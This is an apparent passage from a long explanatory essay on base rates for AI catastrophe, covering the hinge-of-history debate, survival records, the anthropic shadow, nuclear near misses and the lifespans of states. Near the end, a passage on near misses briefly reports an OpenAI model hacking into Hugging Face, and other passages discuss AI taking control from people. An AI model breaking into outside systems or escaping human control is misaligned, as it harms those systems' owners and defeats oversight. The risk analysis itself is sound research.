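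deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, uses a simple version of this argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A lifetime of 100 years covers about 0.03% of the 300,000 years that humans have existed (deBoer's own figure, 0.33%, is ten times too high), so Harari has little reason to think that his life overlaps with the most important period.

### MacAskill's argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that this is probably false. He defines a time's influence as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it for later. This definition depends on what people know. If some hunter-gatherers had a chance to shape all of later history but could not have known it, they lived at a pivotal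 time but were not influential.

The definition suits MacAskill's purpose of deciding whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it. At a 5% return, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities. The definition is less useful for forecasting, because a catastrophe could happen in a century when nobody can do much to prevent it. Other definitions have problems too. *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (Roussos, Adler and colleagues, 2025) examines six definitions, proposes a seventh, and finds that none fully meets its three criteria.

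MacAskill then asks how likely the claim is before considering any specific evidence, reasoning as if he were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. By the same reasoning, a Scot's prior probability of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are yet to live, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million.

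Suppose civilization lasts 100,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential. The prior probability that this century is the most influential is then 1 in 100,000, or odds of 1 to 99,999. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the evidence's Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if this century is the most influential than if it is not. Raising the probability to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, therefore takes a Bayes factor of 99,999 / 9, or about 11,000.

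| Evidence | Bayes factor | Probability that this century is the most influential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001% |
| One randomized trial that just reaches statistical significance | 3 | 0.003% |
| Evidence that statisticians call "decisive" | 100 | 0.1% |
| Two independent pieces of "decisive" evidence | 10,000 | 9% |

MacAskill thinks the arguments about AI fall far short of this. They are informal, and he doubts that they deserve much more weight than one good trial. Forecasters have more data on AI now than they did in 2020, but most of it is about how quickly AI is improving and is of little use for judging whether AI will determine the rest of history.

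### The shuffled deck

One reply is that ordinary evidence often overturns tiny priors. If a friend shuffles a deck of cards and reads out the order, the prior for that exact order is about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet a listener should believe it. Even if the friend reads out a wrong order 1% of the time, the listener can be about 99% confident, because a mistake could produce any of a vast number of orders and is very unlikely to produce this one.

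MacAskill accepts this, but he thinks the hinge claim is more like a report that a deck came out in perfect order. Even if only one deck in a thousand goes unshuffled, a missed shuffle is a far better explanation for that order than luck. Similarly, people may believe the hinge claim because they overrate events they can see around them. MacAskill adds that people who want more action against extinction, himself included, may be biased toward arguments that support it. People who are wrong about which century matters most therefore tend to pick their own, whereas people who misread cards aren't biased toward any particular order.

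The disagreement then depends on how often an ordinary century looks decisive to the people living in it. If one in a hundred does, looking decisive has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises the probability to only 0.1%. But some unusual features of the present don't depend on anyone's sense of importance. Nuclear weapons exist, and programmable computers are less than a century old. We also live in roughly the first 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*. If humanity lasts for the billion years or so that Earth will remain habitable, the prior probability of being that early was only 0.03%, but dated fossils are enough evidence to overcome it.

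### Whether early centuries deserve more weight

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on an early version of MacAskill's argument, rejected the even prior. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of one group's values can each happen only once, so the probability should be higher for early centuries than for late ones. Ord used the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that Freitas-Groff applied to threatening inventions. After 2,000 centuries without such an event, this prior gives about a 1 in 4,000 chance of one in the next century. Ord preferred to count people instead of centuries. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which raises the chance to about 2.5%.

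MacAskill replies that Ord's prior depends heavily on the choice of reference class and would have implied that the most influential people very probably lived in the past. He also sees no reason to treat "most influential" differently from "most beautiful." That last objection is weak, because extinction rules out every later turning point, while a beautiful person doesn't prevent a more beautiful one from being born later. The objection about reference classes is stronger, because Ord's result changes with the starting date, just as Laplace's rule gives different AGI dates depending on when the count begins.

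Neither prior is clearly right, and this uncertainty weakens MacAskill's conclusion. Someone who puts one-tenth of their weight on Ord's 2.5% and nine-tenths on the even prior starts at about 0.25%. To reach 10%, they need a Bayes factor of 44, instead of the 11,000 needed under the even prior alone.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, makes a different objection. MacAskill's claim includes the assumption that humanity will have a vast future, whereas Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 100,000 centuries remain. The prior that this century is the most influential is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/100,000, or just over 10%. Dividing 1 by the expected number of centuries, about 90,000, would wrongly give a prior of 1 in 90,000. Nearly all of the 10% comes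 from the case where no later century exists to be more influential. MacAskill's low prior therefore can't show that the risk of extinction is low, because it is calculated on the assumption that humanity survives.

Parfit gave few reasons for his claim. He pointed to how fast the world had changed over two centuries, to the coming power to transform "ourselves and our successors," and to the chance of spreading through the galaxy, after which no single disaster could end humanity. MacAskill agrees that rapid growth and life on a single planet make the present unusual, and he considers growth the best argument against his own view. But he thinks these are reasons to single out the next few thousand years rather than this century. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential century is one of the next 100, each of those centuries has, on average, a 0.1% chance of being the most influential.

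He also argues that influence has risen with knowledge and should keep rising. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by leaving money for people today to use. Mogensen points out that this argument implies the present is the most influential time so far, which is also unlikely under an even prior.

### Growth that can't last

Karnofsky argues, without relying on a prior, that the present is unusual because output can't keep growing by 2% a year for another 10,000 years. Over that period it would multiply by 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* gives a growth factor of 3 × 10^70 for 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so by then each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. The argument goes back to Hanson, whose version, as Vinding quotes it, has output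 doubling every 15 years and growing by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky responds to readers who objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. They are right about modest amounts of growth, since people already pay for better software that needs no extra matter. But their argument is much harder to believe when a single atom has to provide more value than everything the world now produces.

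Growth of about 2% a year is a brief episode, almost certainly shorter than 10,000 years. Karnofsky concludes that this century is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be. This growth could end in stagnation, collapse, or an explosion that soon reaches physical limits. At 30% a year, output would grow by a factor of 10^70 in about 600 years.

But the limit doesn't determine which of these will happen, or when, or whether AI will be involved. It is consistent with both a slowdown spread over the next thousand years and an explosion in the 2030s. If fast growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%. Some readers told Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he replies that people who take the long view are less likely to dismiss strange futures.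 That is a good reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't make an early date more likely.

### The burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to work out how much evidence a forecast about this century needs. He starts with a prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, depending on when humans began and assuming that humanity's future is as long as its past. He then raises it to about 1 in 1,000. One way to reach that figure is to assume a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within 10,000 years, and to divide that chance equally among the 100 centuries.

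He himself estimates a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another. He acknowledges that he has to justify the roughly hundredfold gap. To do so, he needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430, which is still more than "decisive."

To help close the gap, he cites Davidson's estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 and the long-run acceleration of economic growth. He also rejects the idea that AI forecasters have a long record of false alarms. Optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, so there has been roughly one wave of failed forecasts about human-level AI.

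These arguments mainly support the first step of his estimate, a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century. He then gives at least a 50% chance that humans would stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a civilization lasting billions of years. The three multiply to about 17%. The history of AI forecasts and the growth record provide very little evidence about the last two steps.

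### The time of perils

A disaster this century could deprive humanity of a vast future only if humanity would otherwise have had one. Many people who worry about extinction therefore assume that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the time of perils.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose every century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% per century and 999 if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* whatever *r* is, because a higher risk makes the reduction larger but also makes humanity more likely to die out soon afterward.

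A time of perils changes the result. This table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterward | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Prevention has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting this are inadequate. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how that would reduce the risk so far and so fast. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on the environment. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame new technology.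 Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but an engineered disease or a hostile AI system could probably reach Mars. Natural risks are also a small part of the total, since Ord puts them at 1 in 10,000 this century and the total risk at 1 in 6.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. This may be the most important case for anyone who expects superintelligent AI soon, so omitting it leaves a major gap in his criticism. His criticism also concerns the value of preventing a catastrophe rather than its probability. Someone could accept all of it, still put the risk from AI at 20%, and want to reduce that risk for the sake of people alive today.

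### Importance as evidence of a short future

The Doomsday Argument treats our birth rank, or place in the order of all human births, as evidence about how long humanity will last. Suppose the total number of humans will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and about 60 billion were born before us. A randomly chosen person is 1,000 times as likely to have our birth rank if the total is 100 billion, so our rank favors a short future. Some philosophers add a second principle, that existing at all is evidence for a larger population. It multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, which cancels the effect of birth rank.

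*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) adapts the doomsday argument by using people's importance instead of their birth order. Suppose 10 billion people live during the time of perils and can affect whether humanity survives it, and nobody else is as important. They make up 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Someone who gave the smaller total a 5% chance, and then learned that they were one of these people, should multiply its odds by 1,000, which raises its probability to 98%.

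Mogensen argues that the second principle can't also cancel this shift, because it has already cancelled the one from learning that one is "here now," which implies an early birth but not importance. This step is doubtful because, in his example, the same 10 billion people are important whether the future is short or long. Someone who knows exactly where and when they live may therefore learn nothing more about the future from finding out that they are important.

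If the argument does work, we can't avoid its conclusion by assuming that risk stays high forever, because a risk of 15% per century makes extinction within 3,000 years more than 99% likely. Mogensen leans instead toward the view that we have much less power over the long-run future than we think. That would make us less important and remove the evidence for a short future, but it would not make AI any safer.

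## What humanity's long survival shows

More often, people treat humanity's past as a reason for confidence. *Homo sapiens* has survived ice ages, plagues, famines and giant volcanic eruptions. They argue that if anything could easily wipe out the species, it would have done so by now, so humanity will probably survive AI too.

### A limit on the yearly risk

Part of this reasoning is sound, and a little algebra shows how far it goes. Let *m* be the chance that humanity dies out in any one year, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*, and the chance of surviving *T* years in a row is:

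(1 − m)^T ≈ e^(−mT)

The approximation is close when *m* is small. Survival is less than 10% likely when e^(−mT) is below 0.1, which happens when *mT* is above the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. A yearly risk above 2.3/*T* is therefore hard to square with *T* years of survival. The limit depends entirely on which record a forecaster uses:

| Record of survival | Years | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving that long | The same risk continued to 2100 |
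|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% |
| *Homo sapiens*, from a fossil found in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.05% |
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils found in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% |
| The nuclear age, since 1945 | 81 | 2.8% | 88% |
| The years since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 44% | Almost 100% |

The last two rows use the exact formula because the approximation is poor for large risks. The final column gives the highest risk that each record does not make implausible. The true risk could be far lower, so these figures are not forecasts.

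The first three limits come from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They used humanity's record of survival to put an upper limit on the total risk from all natural causes, including hazards that nobody has thought of. They also applied a stricter test, which excludes yearly risks above about 1 in 14,000 because humanity would then have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years.

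The two-million-year record gives the tightest limit but is the hardest to defend, because the genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and all except *Homo sapiens* have died out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence. Estimates from fossils put the extinction rate of a typical mammal species at no more than about 1.8 in a million per year, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers happen much more often, every 17,000 years by one estimate, but people seem able to survive them. The most severe eruption of the past two million years was about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

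The 10% in the table is the chance of surviving if the risk is that high, not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on the prior. If someone initially thought a yearly risk of 3% was ten times as likely as one of 0.1%, they would find the two about equally likely after 81 years of survival.

### Why the long record leaves out AI

The 200,000-year record puts an upper limit on risk only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it can't rule out much higher risks from nuclear weapons and other dangers that earlier people never faced. Surviving a volcanic winter did not test whether people can control a machine more capable than themselves. For man-made risks a forecaster has to use a much shorter record, and the nuclear age gives an upper limit about 2,400 times as high as the one from 200,000 years.

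Even the nuclear age provides little evidence about AI risk, because the formula limits only the average risk over the whole period. Seventy-seven years with no risk followed by four years at 44% a year would leave the same 10% chance of survival as 81 years at 2.8% a year. Even four years may be too many to count. If no AI system has yet been able to take control from people, humanity has not yet faced that danger, and its survival so far places no upper limit on the risk.

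The long record is more useful for dangers that are partly natural. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the strict limit allows. With the limit based on the genus, the factor is 870.

Survival is also some evidence that humanity is hard to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, and that people can learn about a threat and respond to it. These are good reasons to doubt that most disasters would cause extinction. They are less reassuring about a hostile AI system, which, unlike a volcano, could look for survivors and adjust to their defenses.

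### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers have doubted that survival is good evidence even about natural risks. Because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, observers on any planet will find that their ancestors survived, whether the danger was tiny or enormous.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised this objection to an argument that particle accelerators are safe. Some people had feared that collisions at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole. A safety report answered that if such a disaster were possible, natural events such as cosmic ray collisions would be far more likely to trigger it. The Earth's long survival might then seem reassuring. But Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that even if disasters destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, people would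 still find themselves in a region that had survived.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date of Earth's formation instead of its survival. If such disasters were frequent, nearly all civilizations would arise early in the universe's history, before their region was hit. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. From this, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than once per billion years on average. They excluded disasters that only new technology makes possible, so their result doesn't cover AI either.

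*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the problem. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because no observers would have remained. The paper illustrates it with a model from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). Suppose a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on all 500 planets without an eruption. Somebody can therefore study the past on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 9%, had an eruption. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

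The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier, and it has no upper limit. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates." They thought the bias affected estimates based mainly on traces left on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash, and recommended using other evidence where it exists. For example, astronomers can count nearby asteroids directly.

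If they are right, a long record of survival is worth very little, and the first three limits in the table are unreliable.

### Thomas's supervolcano

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record is a reliable guide after all. He imagines a world with one person per generation. A supervolcano erupts before each generation with unknown probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with known probability *Q*. Jack, who lives in the *n*th generation, learns from the rocks that eruptions came before a fraction *f* of the generations so far. Life must have survived all of these eruptions, because Jack is alive.

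Thomas thinks that if *n* is large, Jack should be confident that *P* is close to *f*, just as if he had tossed a coin many times and counted the heads. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Life has survived for a long time, which is evidence that eruptions are rare.
2. Given that life survived, there were probably fewer eruptions than the true rate would normally produce, so the observed frequency points to a higher true rate.
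3. The two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

The cancellation is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that *Q* is 10% and that Jack, in the eleventh generation, finds one past eruption. He compares two possible rates, one eruption every two generations and one every eleven:

| What Jack learns | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | What it favors |
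|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | The lower rate, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | The higher rate, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower rate, by 72 to 1 |

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 11 times and gets one head. That result also favors a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by 72 to 1, so the deadliness of the eruptions has no effect on the ratio.

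The factor of 5.5 comes from the second row. If the true rate is 1 in 2, survivors will on average find one eruption per 11 generations, as Ćirković and colleagues calculated. But Jack doesn't know the true rate and has to infer it from what he finds, so he also needs the first row. Thomas compares ignoring that row to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test result without considering how likely the disease was before the test.

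The same reasoning applies if eruptions always kill everyone. Jack's record must then be empty, and on the shadow view he could learn nothing from it. Thomas replies that an empty record over many generations still supports a rate near zero, just as a thousand tails in a row would support a very low chance of heads.

Thomas uses a second observer, Jill, to argue that it doesn't matter that Jack could not have found any other record. Jill studies the Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, so she could have found the Earth dead. Instead she learns that life there has lasted *n* generations with eruptions at frequency *f*, and she concludes that *P* is close to *f*. Jack can know everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is evidence about volcanoes.

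Tegmark and Bostrom estimated with 95% confidence that the average wait between cosmic disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Counting survival as evidence raises that minimum to about 4.5 billion years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also worried about the shadow, so they tested whether the time humans needed to develop science could distort their limits. In their simplest model, the worst distortion moved the limit only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The effect was small because, if extinction were common, the few species that survived long enough to do science would mostly be those that developed it unusually fast, and they would have short records of survival. The distortion became severe only if science almost never arrived early. Thomas thinks even that case needs no correction, because evidence that humanity needed a very long time to develop science would also show that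 it survived for a very long time.

### Two groups of centenarians

Survivorship bias, the error of treating surviving cases as typical of all cases, is a real problem in other settings. Thomas describes a researcher who looks for ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher could have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy.

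In a second version, David picks ten people at random while they are young, and all ten live to 100. Their survival is excellent evidence that something other than luck was involved, because if one person in a hundred normally lives that long, the chance of all ten doing so by luck is 1 in 10^20. In both versions David ends up with ten healthy centenarians, but in the first he chose them because they had survived. Historians can make the same mistake if they study only the societies that lasted long enough to leave good records.

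Thomas doesn't claim that Jack's situation exactly matches either group, so he needs the longer argument about Jill. But the comparison shows that a defender of the shadow has to establish that something guaranteed we would observe a planet with survivors, however dangerous planets are. Our survival would be uninformative if there were such a guarantee.

### What could bring the shadow back

The argument about Jill relies on Thomas's premise that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, without first working out how each outcome would affect the number of people who ever live. He expects some readers to dispute this premise, and it conflicts with some theories of how to reason from one's own existence.

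*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a forum post, applies the two principles from the debate over the Doomsday Argument to the Cold War. The first is to reason as if one were a randomly chosen person, and the second is to treat one's existence as evidence for a larger population. Suppose a cold war was equally likely beforehand to carry a 99% or a 10% chance of extinction. The chance of surviving is 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so someone alive afterward should lower the probability of the 99% case from 50% to 1.1%. Both principles give this answer because every remaining possibility in the example contains the same number of people.

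The anthropic shadow applies only under unusual assumptions. There must be a great many inhabited planets that all face the same unknown risk, and people must compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their own planet's history. Because such observers will exist somewhere whatever the risk is, humanity's survival then gives no evidence about the size of the risk, and only the second row of Jack's table remains.

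Such a narrow reference class is hard to justify, and it is hard even to define the same stage of history for an alien species. The class also leads to strange conclusions. If a million hikers eat the same unidentified mushroom, which kills either 99% of people or 1%, some will survive in either case. A survivor who used this kind of reference class would therefore consider the mushroom no safer than they did before eating it. Most people would correctly take their own survival as evidence that the mushroom is the less deadly kind.

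*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) presents a newer framework that also counts existence as evidence. It multiplies the chance that a particular person exists by the chance of selecting that person from all observers. The first factor is higher if life tends to survive, which agrees with Thomas's first step. The second is higher in worlds with fewer observers, and the same kind of factor produces the Doomsday Argument that Mogensen adapted. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough. That condition counts against the narrow class that the anthropic shadow argument requires.

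Thomas's reply is therefore convincing, at least for anyone who rejects that narrow class, and the limits on natural risk can stand. But it doesn't lengthen the record for AI, because survival is good evidence about a danger only for the period in which people have been exposed to it.

### What near misses add

When the record is short, near-disasters can be more informative than the absence of disaster. The best known is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount that President Kennedy put the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at no less than one in three, and perhaps as high as one in two. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly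 because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

A forecaster can estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war by multiplying the yearly rate of such crises by the chance that each one leads to war. Two crises in 81 years is a rate of about 2.5% a year. If each crisis has a one in three chance of leading to war, the risk averages 0.8% a year, or 46% by 2100. With a 1% chance per crisis, the risk averages 0.025% a year, or about 1.8% by 2100.

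The absence of nuclear war since 1945 barely helps to choose between these estimates. Eighty-one years without nuclear war is 51% likely under the first estimate and 98% likely under the second, so it favors the second, lower estimate by less than two to one. Studying the two crises closely can help much more, for example by showing whether Petrov's superiors would have spotted the error without him.

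Simply counting near misses is less useful, because each one is also a disaster that people escaped. Suppose each of the 81 years could bring one dangerous event, and that at the start every rate of such events and every level of deadliness is equally likely. Under a formula from Ćirković and colleagues, the expected yearly chance of a fatal event is 0.6% after no near misses, 0.9% after two and 1.1% after ten. More near misses make the events look more common but also easier to survive, so a forecaster needs to know how close each one came to being fatal.

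Most people would probably survive many kinds of nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause human extinction. Under that assumption and Kennedy's lower estimate of the odds of war, the extinction risk in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest limit on natural risk. They use this to suggest that man-made risks are greater than natural ones.

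However, this comparison uses the most dangerous year of the nuclear age. Averaged over all 81 years, the risk from the same crisis is about 1 in 243,000 a year, which is below both limits they draw from 200,000 years of survival. Their conclusion may still be right, because those limits are upper bounds and the actual natural risk is probably much lower. The extinction rate for mammals estimated from fossils, for instance, is about 1 in 560,000 a year. But the man-made figure depends heavily on the assumed 0.1%.

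The absence of near misses is also evidence about how likely catastrophes are. If humanity had survived natural disasters only through extraordinary luck, other species should show signs of the same disasters. Yet most great apes did not suffer a population collapse around the time of the eruption 74,000 years ago. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits Michael Vassar with a similar point about nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so if such wars were very likely, most people alive after the invention of nuclear weapons would be living in the aftermath of one.

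AI has already produced incidents that forecasters can study, such as the OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from that incident, a forecaster would need to know how many other safeguards would have had to fail before people lost control, and how likely each failure was. The nuclear cases show how much these figures matter, since raising the chance of escalation from 1% to one in three increases the yearly risk 33-fold.

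## What the fall of earlier states and civilizations shows

*Homo sapiens* has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, but most states have lasted only a few centuries. People use this history to support two opposite arguments about AI. The pessimistic one is:

1. Every earlier civilization has ended.
2. Modern civilization resembles them in the ways that matter.
3. It will therefore end too, and AI may be what ends it.

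The optimistic one starts from the same events:

1. Many civilizations have collapsed.
2. People survived every collapse and usually built new states afterward.
3. People would therefore survive a collapse that AI caused.

Both conclusions could be true, because a political order can end without the species dying out. The claim that every earlier civilization has ended is also partly true by definition, since people call a civilization "earlier" only once it is over. It leaves out the about 200 states that exist today. A forecaster needs to know how often states end, because "it will end" could mean in ten years or in ten thousand.

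### Whether states become fragile with age

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Their lifespans followed an exponential distribution, the pattern a constant risk produces. With that average, an empire has about a 4% chance of falling in any decade, whether it is 20 years old or 200.

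A larger study reached a different conclusion. In 2023 Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues studied 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. The states came from MOROS, a database Kemp had built. The team also analyzed 291 societies from a second database, Seshat. In both databases, the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly constant, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The researchers suggest that states lose resilience as inequality grows, elites fight one another or farming damages the land.

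Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied 168 empires and again found that the risk of falling stayed constant as they aged. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, close to the 207 that a constant risk predicts. A statistical test found no significant departure from that prediction, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti had calculated the prediction using the average from the same data.

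Survivorship bias could explain the disagreement. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) points out that a state that fell within a few years may have left too little for archaeologists to find. Historians may also classify such a state as an uprising rather than a state, as they could the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. Seshat's compilers mostly sampled once a century, so a state that lasted 30 years had about a 30% chance of existing on a sampling date.

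Suppose that every state faces the same constant risk and that the average life is 200 years. Suppose also that a state's chance of entering the database rises with its lifespan, from 10% if it lasted ten years to 63% if it lasted a hundred. Out of 1,000 states, 221 fall within their first 50 years, but only 45 of those enter the database. The risk then seems to rise with age:

| Age of the state | True chance of ending in this period | Apparent chance, from the database |
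|---|---|---|
| 0–50 years | 22% | 7% |
| 50–100 | 22% | 14% |
| 100–150 | 22% | 18% |
| 150–200 | 22% | 20% |
| 200–250 | 22% | 21% |

In this example, the apparent risk climbs for two centuries and then nearly levels off, the same pattern Scheffer's team found, although no state becomes more fragile. When Wand fitted a model of this kind to the real data, it described the MOROS data about as well as the aging model did, and the Seshat data slightly less well.

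Wand does not claim to have refuted the aging result, and some evidence for it doesn't depend on lifespans. Resilience describes the Pueblo farmers of what is now the American Southwest, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. But states missing from the databases distort the average lifespan as well as the effect of age. In the example, the states in the database lasted 267 years on average, compared with a true average of 200, so real states may have fallen more often than the databases suggest.

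The dispute hardly matters for an old country. The United States declared independence 250 years ago, and in both models the risk has stopped changing by that age.

### What counts as a state, and as an end

An end date in the databases can mark very different events. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that it may mark the collapse of a whole society, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. A historian could end the Byzantine Empire in 1204, when Crusaders took Constantinople, or in 1453, when the Turks took it. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a computer simulation of the Old World in which only 30% of states collapsed from within and growing neighbors annexed the rest.

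Kemp left some of the most famous collapses out of MOROS, including those of the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because it was unclear whether these societies were states or when they began and ended.

The unit also matters. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath’s Curse*, a history of societal collapse, gives an average of 326 years for states but only 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometers. The historian Arnold Toynbee put the life cycle of a civilization at about 1,200 years, according to *The Imperial Curve of Large Polities*. If the risk is constant and the average length is *L* years, the chance of ending by 2100 is 1 − e^(−74/L):

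| What the forecaster counts | Average length | Chance of ending by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reigns of Chinese emperors | 14 years | 99% |
| The largest empires (Kemp) | 155 years | 38% |
| Ancient empires (Arbesman) | 220 years | 29% |
| Empires of all periods (Ciliberti) | 298 years | 22% |
| States (Kemp) | 326 years | 20% |
| Civilizations (Toynbee) | 1,200 years | 6% |

Even if we exclude the emperors, the chance varies sixfold. A culture can outlast all of these units. About 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca Empire, nearly five centuries after the Spanish conquest.

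The effect of age also depends on whether the unit is a regime or a state. *Cliophysics* found that in many modern African countries, the risk of political change was high just after a new regime formed, then steady, then rising, whereas Scheffer's team found that new states were the safest.

None of the percentages in the table is a chance of human extinction. Most aren't chances of disaster either, because according to Kemp most states ended without a societal collapse. He defines societal collapse as the rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together.

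### Who gained, who lost and who wrote it down

Kemp argues that collapse often helped ordinary people, because many early states were violent hierarchies that lived off their farmers. His modern example is Somalia, where rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991 and central government disappeared. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%, but school enrollment and adult literacy had also fallen.

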